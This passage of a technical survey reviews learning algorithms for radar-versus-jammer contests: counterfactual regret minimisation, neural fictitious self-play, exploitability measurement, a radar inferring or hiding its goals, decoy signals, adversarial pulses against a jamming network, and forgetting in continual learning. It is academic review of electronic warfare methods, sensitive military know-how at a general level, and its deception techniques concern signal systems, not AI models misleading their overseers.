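Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, divides the problem into many small ones by keeping a separate regret for each action at each information state. If all of these regrets stay low, so does the player's regret over the whole game. The average policies of two such players then approach an equilibrium, for the same reason as those of any two low-regret learners.

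Each iteration begins by calculating the counterfactual value of every action a at every information state s:

v(s, a) = sum over positions h in s of (probability that the opponent's choices lead to h) × (average payoff after playing a at h)

The formula is counterfactual because it leaves out the player's own probability of reaching s, as if the player had been trying to get there. If that probability were included, a radar that currently never opens on frequency 1 would give no weight to anything that follows that opening, so it would never find a good continuation.

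The algorithm then averages the values v(s, a) using the current policy's probabilities, which gives v(s), and adds each action's regret to a running total:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + v(s, a) − v(s)

The new policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals:

new π(s, a) = max(R(s, a), 0) / (sum of the same quantity over all actions)

If no total is positive, the usual rule is to choose all actions equally often.

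Suppose the radar used frequency 1 on its first pulse while the jammer aimed at frequency 2, which the jammer does 40 percent of the time. On the next pulse the radar can stay on frequency 1 or switch to frequency 2. The running totals for both choices are 0.10, so the radar currently picks each half the time. Against the jammer's current policy, the average detection probability is 0.9 if the radar stays and 0.6 if it switches.

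| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual value (payoff × 0.4) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Regret, with a current average of 0.30 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| New running total | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| New policy | 80% | 20% |

The jammer updates its own policy in the same way and now aims at frequency 1 more often. If staying is worth 0.5 and switching 0.8, the counterfactual values are 0.20 and 0.32, and the radar's current policy averages 0.224. The regrets are −0.024 and +0.096, so both regret totals become 0.136 and the radar again chooses each option half the time. Current policies can keep swinging like this, so the radar should use its average policy, which converges.

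Ordinary CFR traverses the entire tree in every iteration, which Li and colleagues considered impractical here. They used deep CFR, which replaces the table of regrets with a neural network trained on samples of play. The network can generalize from one history to similar ones. Another network learns the average policy. Both networks are approximations, so the theory no longer guarantees how close the result is to equilibrium.

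### Results against a learning opponent and a fixed one

Li and colleagues trained a radar and a jammer together, using the same algorithm for both. Exploitability fell faster with deep CFR than with a deep Q-network or neural fictitious self-play (explained below). The deep Q-networks did not always converge. The article plots exploitability over training but gives no final figure, so it is better evidence for how the algorithms rank than for how close they came to equilibrium.

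The researchers then held one side's rule fixed and trained the other side against it for 500,000 games. The table shows the radar's detection probability at the end.

| Fixed side | Learning side | Deep CFR | Deep Q-network | Neural fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar uses one frequency for the whole pulse | Jammer (lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Radar never repeats a frequency within a pulse | Jammer (lower is better) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
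| Jammer aims at only two of the frequencies | Radar (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Jammer always copies the first sub-pulse | Radar (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The deep CFR jammer learned sensible tactics. In one sample position against the radar that used a single frequency per pulse, the jammer copied the first sub-pulse 51 percent of the time, since the other two were certain to use the same frequency. Copying is useless against a radar that never repeats a frequency within a pulse. In a sample position against that radar, the jammer spread its noise over the wide band 63 percent of the time.

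But there is always a deterministic best response to a fixed opponent, so a jammer that had found it would not need to mix its options. The deep Q-network held the same radar to 0.68, compared with 0.89 for deep CFR. Deep CFR had therefore missed a much more damaging attack, even though it was better at approaching equilibrium. The deep Q-network did worse than deep CFR in two of the other cases, so neither method was consistently better at exploiting a fixed opponent.

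### Neural fictitious self-play

Fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, is simpler than CFR. Each player chooses a best response to the opponent's average play so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies converge to an equilibrium.

The Q-learners in the six-slot loop worked almost like fictitious play, except that they gave half the weight to the latest slot instead of weighting all past slots equally. Under fictitious play, the link and the jammer would still keep switching channels in response to each other, but as the record of past slots grew, each switch would take longer and change the averages less. The link's use of the better channel would approach 25 percent, and the jammer's coverage of it would approach 75 percent.

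In a large game, finding each best response means solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates this process by continuously training two networks for each player. The best-response network is a deep Q-network that learns to beat the opponent. The average-policy network learns to imitate the player's own best responses from throughout training. Its memory holds a uniform sample of those responses, so early behaviour counts as much as recent behaviour.

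The player usually acts on the average-policy network, and on the best-response network perhaps 10 percent of the time. The opponent therefore trains mostly against an average policy, as fictitious play requires. The imitation memory stores only moves from the best-response network, because otherwise the average-policy network would learn to copy itself.

*Neural Fictitious Self-Play for Radar Antijamming Dynamic Game With Imperfect Information* (Li, Jiu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to a radar and a jammer. A 2023 simulation from the same group extended the approach to a jammer that can split its power among three frequencies. The radar again chose from 27 patterns for each pulse. The jammer could not listen and transmit at the same time, so it also had to decide how many sub-pulses to spend listening. The radar and jammer trained together for 400,000 games, and the radar's detection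 probability settled at about 0.57.

The researchers repeated the training with coarser and finer units of jamming power.

| Smallest share of power the jammer can assign | Jammer's actions per pulse | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 199 | about 0 |
| One fifth | 64 | about 0 |
| One half | 19 | 0.05 |
| All of it | 10 | 0.07 |

The group concluded that a jammer with more actions can find its optimal strategy, which lets the game reach a true equilibrium. Another possible reason is that a jammer able to split its power has less need to randomise. A jammer that must put all its power on one frequency at a time can cover several only by switching unpredictably between them, and the exact probabilities may be hard for a network to learn. In this coarsest version of the game, the radar favoured the frequency with the second-strongest echo, while the jammer favoured the one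 with the strongest. The equilibrium of the two-channel game has the same pattern.

The simulation also included two versions of a deep Q-network. With the first, both detection probability and exploitability kept fluctuating. The second recorded an average policy but never acted on it during training. Its detection probability became steady, but the policy remained highly exploitable. A steady detection probability during training is therefore weak evidence that a radar is hard to exploit.

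In all four versions, the jammer eventually stopped listening, because it had learned the radar's behavior over many games and listening took time away from transmitting. A jammer in the field would have far less time to learn, so the researchers expect it to listen more. This would move it away from equilibrium and help the radar, as long as listening reveals no more than the model allows.

### A patrol drone and an attacker

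In *Energy as a Concealable State*, Mareddy (2026) tried independent deep Q-learning and then NFSP on a different contest with hidden information. A drone guards four targets on a 5 by 5 grid and must return to its base to recharge. The attacker sees the drone's position but not its remaining charge, although the drone's route may reveal it. An attack lasts three steps, and the drone stops it by reaching the target within that time.

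When the two sides trained as independent deep Q-learners, the drone thwarted an average of 25 percent of attacks in the first half of training and 9 percent in the second. Mareddy describes this as cycling followed by collapse, as the attacker settled on an effective exploit, but acknowledges that the small battery partly explains the collapse. These runs apparently used 12 units of energy, and with that battery a hand-built defender thwarted no attacks by a worst-case attacker. If the best achievable rate is close to zero, the drone's rate would fall towards zero as the attacker learned successfully.

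Runs with bigger batteries give clearer evidence against independent learning. Its average thwart rate stayed between 23 and 30 percent whatever the battery size, while the hand-built defender's rose from 33 percent with 16 units to 71 percent with 28.

An early version of the study reported that NFSP fixed the problem. With 20 units of energy, the drone's average policy thwarted about 87 percent of attacks in one run, but a second run was noisier. A revised version, with "the Limits of Self-Play" in its subtitle, reports instead that neither independent deep Q-learning nor NFSP reached a stable equilibrium. Under both methods, the drone's performance improved briefly and then collapsed.

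The 87 percent figure was suspicious from the start because the hand-built defender with the same battery thwarted only 25 percent of a worst-case attacker's strikes. A learned defence could do better, but a gap that large suggests the attacker in training was weak. The early version had not measured exploitability, which could have exposed the weakness.

The negative result concerns two algorithms on a small grid, with one drone, one attacker and an alarm that identifies the target under attack. It does not contradict the theorem about fictitious play, because the theorem assumes exact best responses and exact averages, and NFSP's networks only approximate both. The success of the radar simulations therefore may not carry over to a game where more is hidden.

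### Whether the special algorithms are needed

Evidence from other games raises doubts about NFSP's advantage over simpler methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven algorithms in five board and dice games with hidden information. They included NFSP, a deep version of CFR (not the one used for the radar), and three general-purpose policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions to increase reward. Over 7,000 training runs, the specialised algorithms failed to outperform the general-purpose ones and usually did worse.

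Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons had tuned the general-purpose methods badly. These methods need a stronger incentive to keep their choices random when they face an opponent. The researchers list radar jamming among the applications that could benefit from switching to these methods, but they did not test it. Four of their five games were similar, they tested only one fictitious play algorithm and one CFR algorithm, and they stopped training at 10 million steps. Beating an ordinary deep Q-network in a radar study still shows less than it might seem, because a deep Q-network that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't represent the randomised policy an equilibrium usually requires.

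### Measuring how exploitable a policy is

Rudolph and colleagues could compare the algorithms reliably because they calculated exploitability exactly. Their program works through the whole game to find the best possible opponent for each side's frozen policy. They define a policy pair's exploitability as half the duality gap, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of researchers who report the whole gap or one side's loss.

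Their games have between 6 and 27 million information states, and each calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds. The four-pulse radar game has about 5 million states for both sides combined, so an exact answer should be feasible there too. A fifth pulse would raise that number to about 670 million.

For games that are too large, *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, describes two substitutes. The first, local best response, looks only one action ahead and assumes a simple continuation, so it needs little computation but can miss attacks that take several moves to prepare. The second is to freeze the policy and train a reinforcement learning agent against it, which is an ordinary single-agent problem because the opponent no longer changes. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) focuses on learning a best response this way in large games.

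Either substitute gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound can be far too low. When the radar never repeated a frequency within a pulse, its detection probability was 0.89 against deep CFR, 0.91 against NFSP and 0.68 against the deep Q-network, and a better attacker might have lowered it further. For the radar that used one frequency per pulse, deep CFR was the most damaging of the three. An evaluator should therefore try several algorithms, not just run one repeatedly.

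*Research on Power Allocation Method for Networked Radar Based on Extended Game* used deep CFR to divide power among several radars facing a swarm of jammers. The radars reached a detection probability of 0.813, better than with a random strategy. This is weaker evidence because it shows that the radars learned something useful, but not how they would perform against a jammer trained against their finished policy.

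### What equilibrium training guarantees

If training reaches an equilibrium, the radar has a guaranteed minimum performance without having to recognise the jammer or adapt to it. This is a considerable advantage when an engagement may end before learning can improve the radar's performance.

The guarantee covers only the actions in the model. In the 2023 simulation, the radar's detection probability at the end of training was lower when the jammer could split its power more finely, down to units of one fifth, even though the radar had trained against each jammer it faced. Against a finer jammer, a radar trained only on the coarsest one could guarantee at most the same detection probability as a radar trained on the finer one, and probably less. Its exploitability in the game with the coarsest jammer would not reveal any shortfall.

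Both radar simulations also covered only noise jamming, not false echoes, so a policy that noise cannot exploit may still have no defence against a false target. *Curiosity Driven MARL Method for Dynamic Waveform Games* includes both kinds of jamming, which greatly enlarges the game, and trains each side against a sample of opponents.

The radar's own options can change too, for instance if a fault disables one of its frequencies. This changes the game, and the radar's old policy may depend on the lost frequency. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that equilibrium solvers assume the structure of the game is fixed, and it studies self-play in which one side loses some of its actions partway through training.

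What a player can observe matters as much as the actions available to it. In the two-channel game, a link playing its equilibrium strategy earns 0.75 units per slot against any jammer that must choose without seeing the link's current channel. Against a jammer that can detect that channel and jam it within the same slot, the link earns nothing.

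## Inferring, deceiving and exploiting an opponent that learns

When a radar or jammer adapts to its opponent, the opponent can observe its responses as well as the channel it uses. These responses can reveal the system's goals, and they also give the opponent a way to steer it.

### Inferring goals from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals that would explain an agent's behaviour. In *Adaptive ECCM for Mitigating Smart Jammers*, Pattanayak, Jain and colleagues (2022) designed a radar that infers a jammer's goals in this way. (ECCM, or electronic counter-countermeasures, is an older name for electronic protection.) Their method relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper presumably likes the first at least as much.

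Suppose a jammer divides a budget of 10 between power on channels A and B, and the radar's signal sets the price of a unit of power on each. The table shows how two jammers respond to two sets of prices.

| | Choice when A costs 1 and B costs 2 | Choice when A costs 2 and B costs 1 | Cost of each choice at the other prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent jammer | 4 on A, 3 on B | 3 on A, 4 on B | 11 |
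| Inconsistent jammer | 2 on A, 4 on B | 4 on A, 2 on B | 8 |

At the first prices, the inconsistent jammer could have bought its later choice for only 8, so it must have preferred the choice it made. At the second prices, it could have bought its earlier choice for 8, so by then it must have preferred the later one. If more power is always better, no fixed goal explains both choices. The consistent jammer's other choice was over budget both times, so its choices don't contradict each other.

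Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, extends this test to any number of choices. In the version given by Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, some utility function explains all the choices exactly when there are numbers φ and positive numbers λ that satisfy, for every pair of choices k and s,

φ(s) − φ(k) ≤ λ(k) · (cost of choice s at the prices for k − cost of choice k at those prices)

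Here φ(k) is the utility of choice k, and λ(k) is the value of a little more budget at that choice. For the inconsistent jammer, the conditions are φ(2) − φ(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and φ(1) − φ(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible. For the consistent jammer, the right-hand sides are λ(1) and λ(2), so equal utilities satisfy both conditions.

Any numbers that pass the test also define a utility function that would produce the observed choices, so the radar can use them to predict responses to new prices. Usually many functions fit, so the radar gets a set of possible goals. With few observations, passing the test is only weak evidence that the jammer is maximizing a utility function. In the example above, a jammer that divided its budget at random would fail only about one time in nine.

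### A radar that leads and a jammer that follows

Knowing the jammer's goals helps a radar that can commit to a policy first. Gupta and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Principal Agent Problem as a Principled Approach to Electronic Counter-Countermeasures in Radar*, borrow a model that economists use for employment contracts. An employer (the principal) cannot observe exactly how much effort a worker (the agent) makes, so it designs the pay so that making the desired effort is in the worker's interest.

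The radar, as the principal, sets a rule in advance for how much pulse power to use at each level of jamming it might detect. The jammer then chooses the jamming power that suits it best under that rule. Each side gains from a favourable signal-to-noise ratio but incurs a penalty proportional to the square of its own power. The radar seeks the rule that gives it the best result once the jammer has responded. Gupta and Krishnamurthy give conditions under which the best rule is to increase pulse power as the detected jamming increases.

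This calculation requires the radar to know the jammer's utility function. Pattanayak, Jain and colleagues have the radar learn it. The radar's signal α and the jammer's response β each have four components, and the jammer maximises

−(θ₁β₁² + … + θ₄β₄²) + λ · (α₁β₁ + … + α₄β₄)

The second part rewards the jammer for putting power where the radar does, and each θ determines how heavily the jammer is penalized for using power in one component. The radar is given everything in the formula except the four values of θ. In each round it sends the signal that would be best if its current estimate were correct, then observes the response. It rules out any values of θ that violate a version of Afriat's inequalities and picks the remaining values that satisfy them by the widest margin.

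Over 50 simulated rounds, the estimate moved closer to the true values and the jammer's utility fell. But this jammer was easy to learn about because its goals never changed, the radar observed its responses without error, and the jammer always gave its best response without considering what this revealed. Under those conditions, the radar hardly needs Afriat's theorem. As long as the jammer stays below its power limit, its best response in each component is β = λα/(2θ), so one response to a signal with power in all four components reveals every θ. If λ is 0.5, a signal of 0.8 and a response of 0.4 imply that θ is 0.5. The theorem's inequalities are more useful when the radar does not know the form of the utility function.

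Pattanayak and colleagues report the jammer's utility, which the radar was trying to lower, but not how accurately the radar tracked its target. The results therefore show that the radar learned the jammer's goals, but not how much this helped it track the target.

### Hiding goals, and what it costs

A jammer designed with this inference in mind could give misleading responses. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021), by several of the same researchers, studies this problem with the roles reversed. A hostile target manoeuvres to provoke reactions from a radar, records them and applies Afriat's test. The radar has to keep tracking the target without revealing what it is maximising.

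If the radar always makes its best choice, its true utility function passes the test by a wide margin and looks like a good explanation. The radar therefore makes slightly worse choices, selected so that its true utility function only just passes. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, have the radar minimise its total loss of utility subject to

margin with the altered choices ≤ (1 − η) · (margin with the best choices)

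A value of 0 for η means no hiding, and 1 means as much as possible. In simulations with 50 probes, the radar's loss grew with η and also depended on the goal being hidden. A radar whose goal was to maximize the sum of the squares of its measurement precisions needed changes about a tenth as large as one whose goal was to maximize the sum of their square roots.

The researchers describe the loss as small, but they give it in units of utility, which are hard to interpret. The two-price example gives a better sense of scale. Suppose a radar divides a budget of 10 between two measurements priced at 1 and 2, and its utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts. Its best choice is 6.67 units of the cheaper measurement and 1.67 of the more expensive one, for a utility of 3.87. If it always chose 3.33 of each, which it can afford at either set of prices, its utility would be 3.65, about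 6 percent lower, and the observer would see no reaction. If the prices were 1 and 5, a constant choice would lower its utility by 25 percent.

When the target observes the radar with some error, it uses a statistical test to decide whether the radar is optimising anything, and the radar tries to cause a false negative. As the radar gives more weight to hiding, its response under the researchers' own method also approaches a constant one, which is the same whatever the target does. To hide completely, the radar must therefore stop adapting and lose whatever benefit adapting gave it.

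A radar can hide its limits in a similar way. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), the observer knows the radar's objective but not its budget. The radar hides the budget by departing from it just enough to mislead the observer.

These methods assume that the observer does not suspect the radar of deception. The researchers leave open what happens when the observer knows that the radar may be hiding something. Such an observer could pay special attention to explanations that barely pass the test.

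### Deceiving a jammer that follows the strongest signal

A link can also choose its signals to control where the jammer transmits. *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks* (Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues, 2021) considers a jammer that monitors every channel and always attacks the one with the strongest signal. Each user of the network transmits on two channels at once, one for data and one as a decoy. If the decoy reaches the jammer more strongly than the data signal, the jammer attacks the decoy, and the data gets through without the link having to keep changing channels.

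The decoy uses power that could have carried data. Let x be the share of a single user's power that goes to the decoy, and let g and h be the fractions of the transmitted power that reach the jammer on the decoy and data channels. The deception works if

x · g ≥ (1 − x) · h

If the jammer receives both channels equally well, the decoy needs half the user's power. If the jammer receives the decoy channel twice as well, a third is enough, so the choice of decoy channel matters. Several users can also transmit the decoy together. If their decoy signals reach the jammer in step, the amplitudes add, and the combined power grows with the square of the number of users. When the jammer receives every channel equally well, two users each need only a fifth of their power for the decoy, and three users each need a tenth. Keeping the signals in step is difficult, but Pourranjbar and colleagues assume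 that the users can do it by measuring the phase of the jamming they receive.

The users don't know how well the jammer receives each channel, so they use Q-learning to choose a data channel, a decoy channel and a decoy power. The reward increases with the data power that reaches the network's access point, and falls if the jammer ignores the decoy or the decoy uses a lot of power.

Dividing power into many levels makes the table large. With three users, five channels and 101 power levels, it would cover about 5 million combinations of power levels and decoy channels, even if the users already knew their best data channels. The method therefore starts with a coarse grid of 1,080 combinations, then searches 1,331 finer adjustments around the best result, and repeats that step at a still finer scale. It reached about 95 percent of the best possible result within 20,000 slots, while ordinary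 Q-learning took three times as long.

A single user with four channels achieved about 60 percent of the received power possible without a jammer. Two users with six channels achieved more than 80 percent. The single user did better than a radio that chose its channel at random with no jammer present, because it had also learned which channels were good. The researchers estimate from theory that the decoy needs at most about 35 percent of a user's power on average, with the maximum occurring for one user with four channels.

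Pourranjbar and colleagues write that once the users have learned the best allocation, neither they nor the jammer has reason to change, but this is true only if the jammer's goal is to hit the strongest signal. A jammer trying to stop data would have good reason to change, because with a single user it could block all the data by attacking the second-strongest signal. The link could respond by sometimes putting its data in the stronger signal, and both sides would again have to guess which of two channels to use. The jammer in this study reacts but follows a fixed rule, so the results show how much a link can gain from a predictable reaction.

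### A jammer that stays silent while the receiver measures it

A jammer can exploit the same weakness in a receiver with several antennas. Jamming from one place reaches the antennas with a characteristic pattern of strengths and phases. If the receiver knows this pattern, it can combine the antenna signals so that the jamming cancels out. To measure the pattern, the receiver reserves a few symbols (short time units of a transmission) during which its own users stay silent, so anything it receives then must be jamming or noise.

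*PyJama* (Ulbricht, Marti and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library that simulates jamming and defences of this kind. The whole simulation is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the jammer's behaviour would affect the receiver's errors. A simulated jammer can then improve by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, instead of by trial and error. In the experiments, a jammer with limited average power learned over 5,000 training steps how to distribute its power across the 14 symbols of a transmission.

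Against an ordinary receiver, a jammer that spread its power evenly spoiled about 7 percent of data blocks, while a trained jammer with the same average power spoiled up to 90 percent.

Against the receiver that cancels jamming, the jammer learned to stay silent during the two symbols the receiver uses to measure the jamming, and to transmit during the rest. The receiver therefore measured only thermal noise and had no pattern to cancel. Ulbricht and colleagues describe the resulting defence as "completely ineffective".

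The defence depended on the jammer behaving the same way during the measurement as afterwards. Nothing forces a jammer to do this, and staying silent during the measurement even helps it. Because the limit applies to average power, a jammer that skips 2 of 14 symbols can use about 17 percent more power in the other 12. Assumptions about what an attacker cannot do, such as react within a millionth of a second, are safer than assumptions about how it usually behaves. An attacker rewarded for damage during training will find any habit it can drop without doing less damage. The radar that hides its goals relies on a similar assumption about its observer, and the radio with an imitation jammer relies on one about how the real jammer learns.

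Making the measurement unpredictable would restore some of the defence. Suppose the receiver and its users secretly picked two of the 14 symbols at random for each transmission, and the jammer could not detect the silence in time to react. A jammer that gave up half of its jamming time by staying silent in half the symbols would escape both measurements in only 23 percent of transmissions.

Because the receiver never changed, the experiment was closer to testing a finished defence against a newly trained attacker than to a contest between two learners. Most of the learned defences described earlier were not tested this way.

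### Pulses designed to mislead a neural network

The decoy exploited a simple rule that the link could discover by experiment. A jammer run by a neural network follows a far more complicated rule, but small changes in its input can cause a wrong decision. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, Beijing Institute of Technology, 2026) uses this weakness to protect a radar. The radar adjusts its pulse parameters so that the jammer misreads the situation and chooses a poor response.

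For example, suppose a simplified jammer measures two properties of a pulse, u and v, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It transmits noise if 2u − 3v is positive and false echoes otherwise. A pulse with u = 0.50 and v = 0.30 scores 0.10, so the jammer transmits noise. If the radar lowers u and raises v by only 0.03 each, the score becomes −0.05 and the jammer switches to false echoes. If the radar can handle false echoes better than noise, it benefits from a change that barely affects the pulse.

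Finding such a change in a network with many inputs requires the gradient, which describes how the output responds to each input. The radar cannot calculate the gradient directly because it has no access to the jammer's network, so it trains a surrogate network to imitate the jammer's observed decisions, a technique called behaviour cloning. Zhang and colleagues also align the surrogate's parameters with those of the jammer's network. If "parameters" here means the network's internal weights, a radar in the field would seldom know them for an enemy jammer.

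The radar then searches for the most misleading pulse by following the surrogate's gradient, taking large steps at first and smaller ones later. After every step, it moves any out-of-range parameter back to the nearest permitted value, so the radar can always transmit the resulting pulse. In experiments, the altered pulses disrupted the jammers and improved the radar's detection of targets under jamming.

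The radio with an imitation jammer also copied its opponent, but it used the copy to predict the next attack. The radar uses its copy to help find inputs that cause the jammer to make mistakes. Both uses depend on the copy staying accurate. If the jammer kept learning, or retrained on the altered pulses, it would probably make different mistakes, and the radar would have to copy it again.

### How much an informed opponent can gain

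The opponents exploited in these four cases had fixed goals, fixed rules or trained policies. An opponent that is still learning can also be exploited, and there is a theory of how much. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) analyses a game that two players repeat many times. One player, the learner, uses an algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero. The other, the optimizer, knows this and plans accordingly.

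Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could get by announcing a randomised policy first and letting the learner choose a best response. The radar in the principal-agent model is a leader of this kind. Against a learner, the optimizer can play nearly the same policy in every round without announcing it, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a learner with low regret can choose other responses in only a small share of rounds. Under mild conditions, the optimizer can therefore guarantee itself almost the full Stackelberg value.

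In a zero-sum game, the optimizer gains nothing from this, because the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary value of the game. Deng and colleagues prove that no other plan does better. To see why, suppose the jammer is the optimizer in the two-channel game. However it divides its strikes between the channels, and in whatever order, one of the link's two fixed choices would have averaged at least 0.75 units, the value of the game. A learning link therefore averages at least 0.75 units minus its average regret, even if the jammer knows its algorithm.

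This is consistent with the finding that a jammer which knew a circling link's current policy could hold the link far below the value of the game, because the jammer can do that only in a single slot. If it keeps attacking the same weakness, the link's policy moves away from that weakness, so the losses do not accumulate.

The limit applies only if the learner's guarantee holds against an opponent that adapts, so it does not protect the two learners in the six-slot loop, which had no guarantee. Each round must also be the same game regardless of what happened before, so the theorem does not cover a jammer that can punish one choice by blocking every channel in the next slot.

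### When power has a cost

Jamming stops being zero-sum when the players' payoffs include their own power consumption, as in Gupta and Krishnamurthy's model. Suppose the jammer in the two-channel game can also stay silent, and transmitting in one slot lowers its payoff as much as letting 0.8 units of data through. At equilibrium, the link uses the better channel about 27 percent of the time. The jammer jams that channel in two thirds of the slots and otherwise stays silent, and the link averages 1 unit per slot.

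If the link instead uses the better channel with 25 percent probability in every slot, jamming either channel stops an average of 0.75 units, which is less than the jamming costs. A no-regret jammer learns to stay silent, and the link averages 1.5 units. The Stackelberg value is slightly higher, at 1.53. To find such a policy, the link must estimate the jammer's costs, which it could do with inverse reinforcement learning. An error in the estimate would do little harm in this example. If the true cost were 0.7, the jammer would continue to jam, and the link would still average 0.75.

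A link is less certain to get the Stackelberg value against several learning jammers than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners gets less than that value.

An optimizer can also get more than the Stackelberg value, but only if the game is not zero-sum and the learner has at least three actions. In the cases that Deng and colleagues construct, the learner is also "mean-based", meaning it nearly always plays the action with the best total so far. Multiplicative weights and Exp3, the algorithms behind the learning radars of 2026, are both mean-based.

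The following game is adapted from their proof. The optimizer chooses a row and the learner a column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it openly plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. The Stackelberg value of this game is 0.

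Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows the total each of the learner's actions would have earned up to three different moments in the game.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until about round 550 and Right from then on. Middle is the best response to Bottom throughout the second half, but the learner avoids it because of its poor record from the first half. The optimizer collects 2 units in each of the last 450 rounds, for an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

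By the usual measure, the learner has no regret, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action played in every round would have earned more. A stricter measure, called swap regret, does reveal the problem. It compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by replacing every play of one action with another. If the learner had played Middle in the 450 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 450 more.

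Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg value from a learner with low swap regret. With only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, which is why the learner in their example needs a third action. Blum and Mansour's procedure converts an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, so a radar or jammer that is penalized for the power it uses could use the procedure to protect itself against such manipulation.

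## Jammers that change and defences that must keep up, 2024 to 2026

An opponent can exploit a learner that relies on an outdated record, but also a radio that adapts quickly. The radio may adjust so completely to the current jammer that it no longer counters the previous one well, and an opponent who knows this can switch back.

### How a network forgets

Correcting one entry in a Q-learning table doesn't change the others. A neural network calculates all its estimates from the same weights, so training against a new jammer also changes the estimates it learned against the old one. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

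Suppose a jammer has two patterns, A and B. It uses A until the link has learned to avoid it, switches to B until the link has adapted to B and forgotten A, and then returns to A. The link must relearn after each switch, while the jammer only has to retrieve a stored pattern. The jammer of 2020 similarly alternated between attack and silence.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in a simulated car that learned four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the three algorithms tested lost the first skill soon after the second task began. The third, which trains on a stored record of its latest million steps (a replay buffer), kept the first skill until about step 1.25 million, by which time new experience had overwritten part of the old. When trained on a random mix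 of the four tasks, all three algorithms did about as well as when they learned each task alone, so the networks had room for all four skills.

One remedy for forgetting, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Nolle and colleagues tried it on one of the algorithms prone to forgetting. At best, it reduced the average drop in success rate on earlier tasks from 90 percentage points to 76.

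### Setting weights aside for each jammer

Davaslioglu, Kompella and colleagues (MILCOM 2024) tested a stronger remedy on a simulated four-channel link in *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting in Jamming Mitigation*. The first jamming pattern sweeps through the channels in order at full power. The second follows a ten-slot schedule that spreads power unevenly over several channels at once. In each slot the link senses all four channels, then chooses a channel and one of three data rates for the next slot.

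Their method, PackNet, reserves part of the network for each pattern:

1. Train the network on the first pattern.
2. Rank the weights in each layer by size and set the smallest 50 or 75 percent to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to repair the damage, then freeze them.
4. Train only the freed weights on the next pattern, and repeat.

The researchers trained a deep Q-network on the sweep and then on the second pattern, froze it, and switched the jammer back to the sweep. They did the same with PackNet, and also tested a network trained only on the second pattern. The table shows the mean reward over five runs.

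| Network | Mean reward against the sweep |
|---|---|
| Trained only on the second pattern | 0.080 |
| Trained on the sweep, then retrained | 0.079 |
| PackNet | 0.829 |

The retrained network did no better than one that had never been trained on the sweep. PackNet earned about ten times as much reward, but the reward scale makes this less impressive than it sounds. The fastest data rate earns 2 on a clear channel and loses 2 on a fully jammed one. A link that always dodged the sweep at this rate would average 2. A link that simply stayed on one channel at the same rate would be hit in one slot out of four and average 1, or somewhat less because the simulator ends a run after three collisions in ten slots. PackNet therefore prevented a collapse, but its reward does not show that it could still dodge the sweep. The results also varied widely between runs, with a reported spread of 0.597 around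 the mean.

Forgetting such a simple pattern may do little harm, because another algorithm in the same study, soft actor-critic, learned the sweep from scratch in about three training epochs. When the jammer switched to a third pattern that combined the first two, PackNet reached its final performance 20 to 40 epochs before the other networks, but they all ended at the same level.

PackNet also has a limited supply of weights. If each new pattern takes half of the remaining weights, less than 1 percent is left after seven patterns. To reuse what it learned for an earlier pattern, PackNet has to switch off the weights it added later, so the link must recognise which pattern has returned. That was easy in this test because only the sweep put full power on a channel. Two patterns that differed only in the order of the channels would look the same in any single slot.

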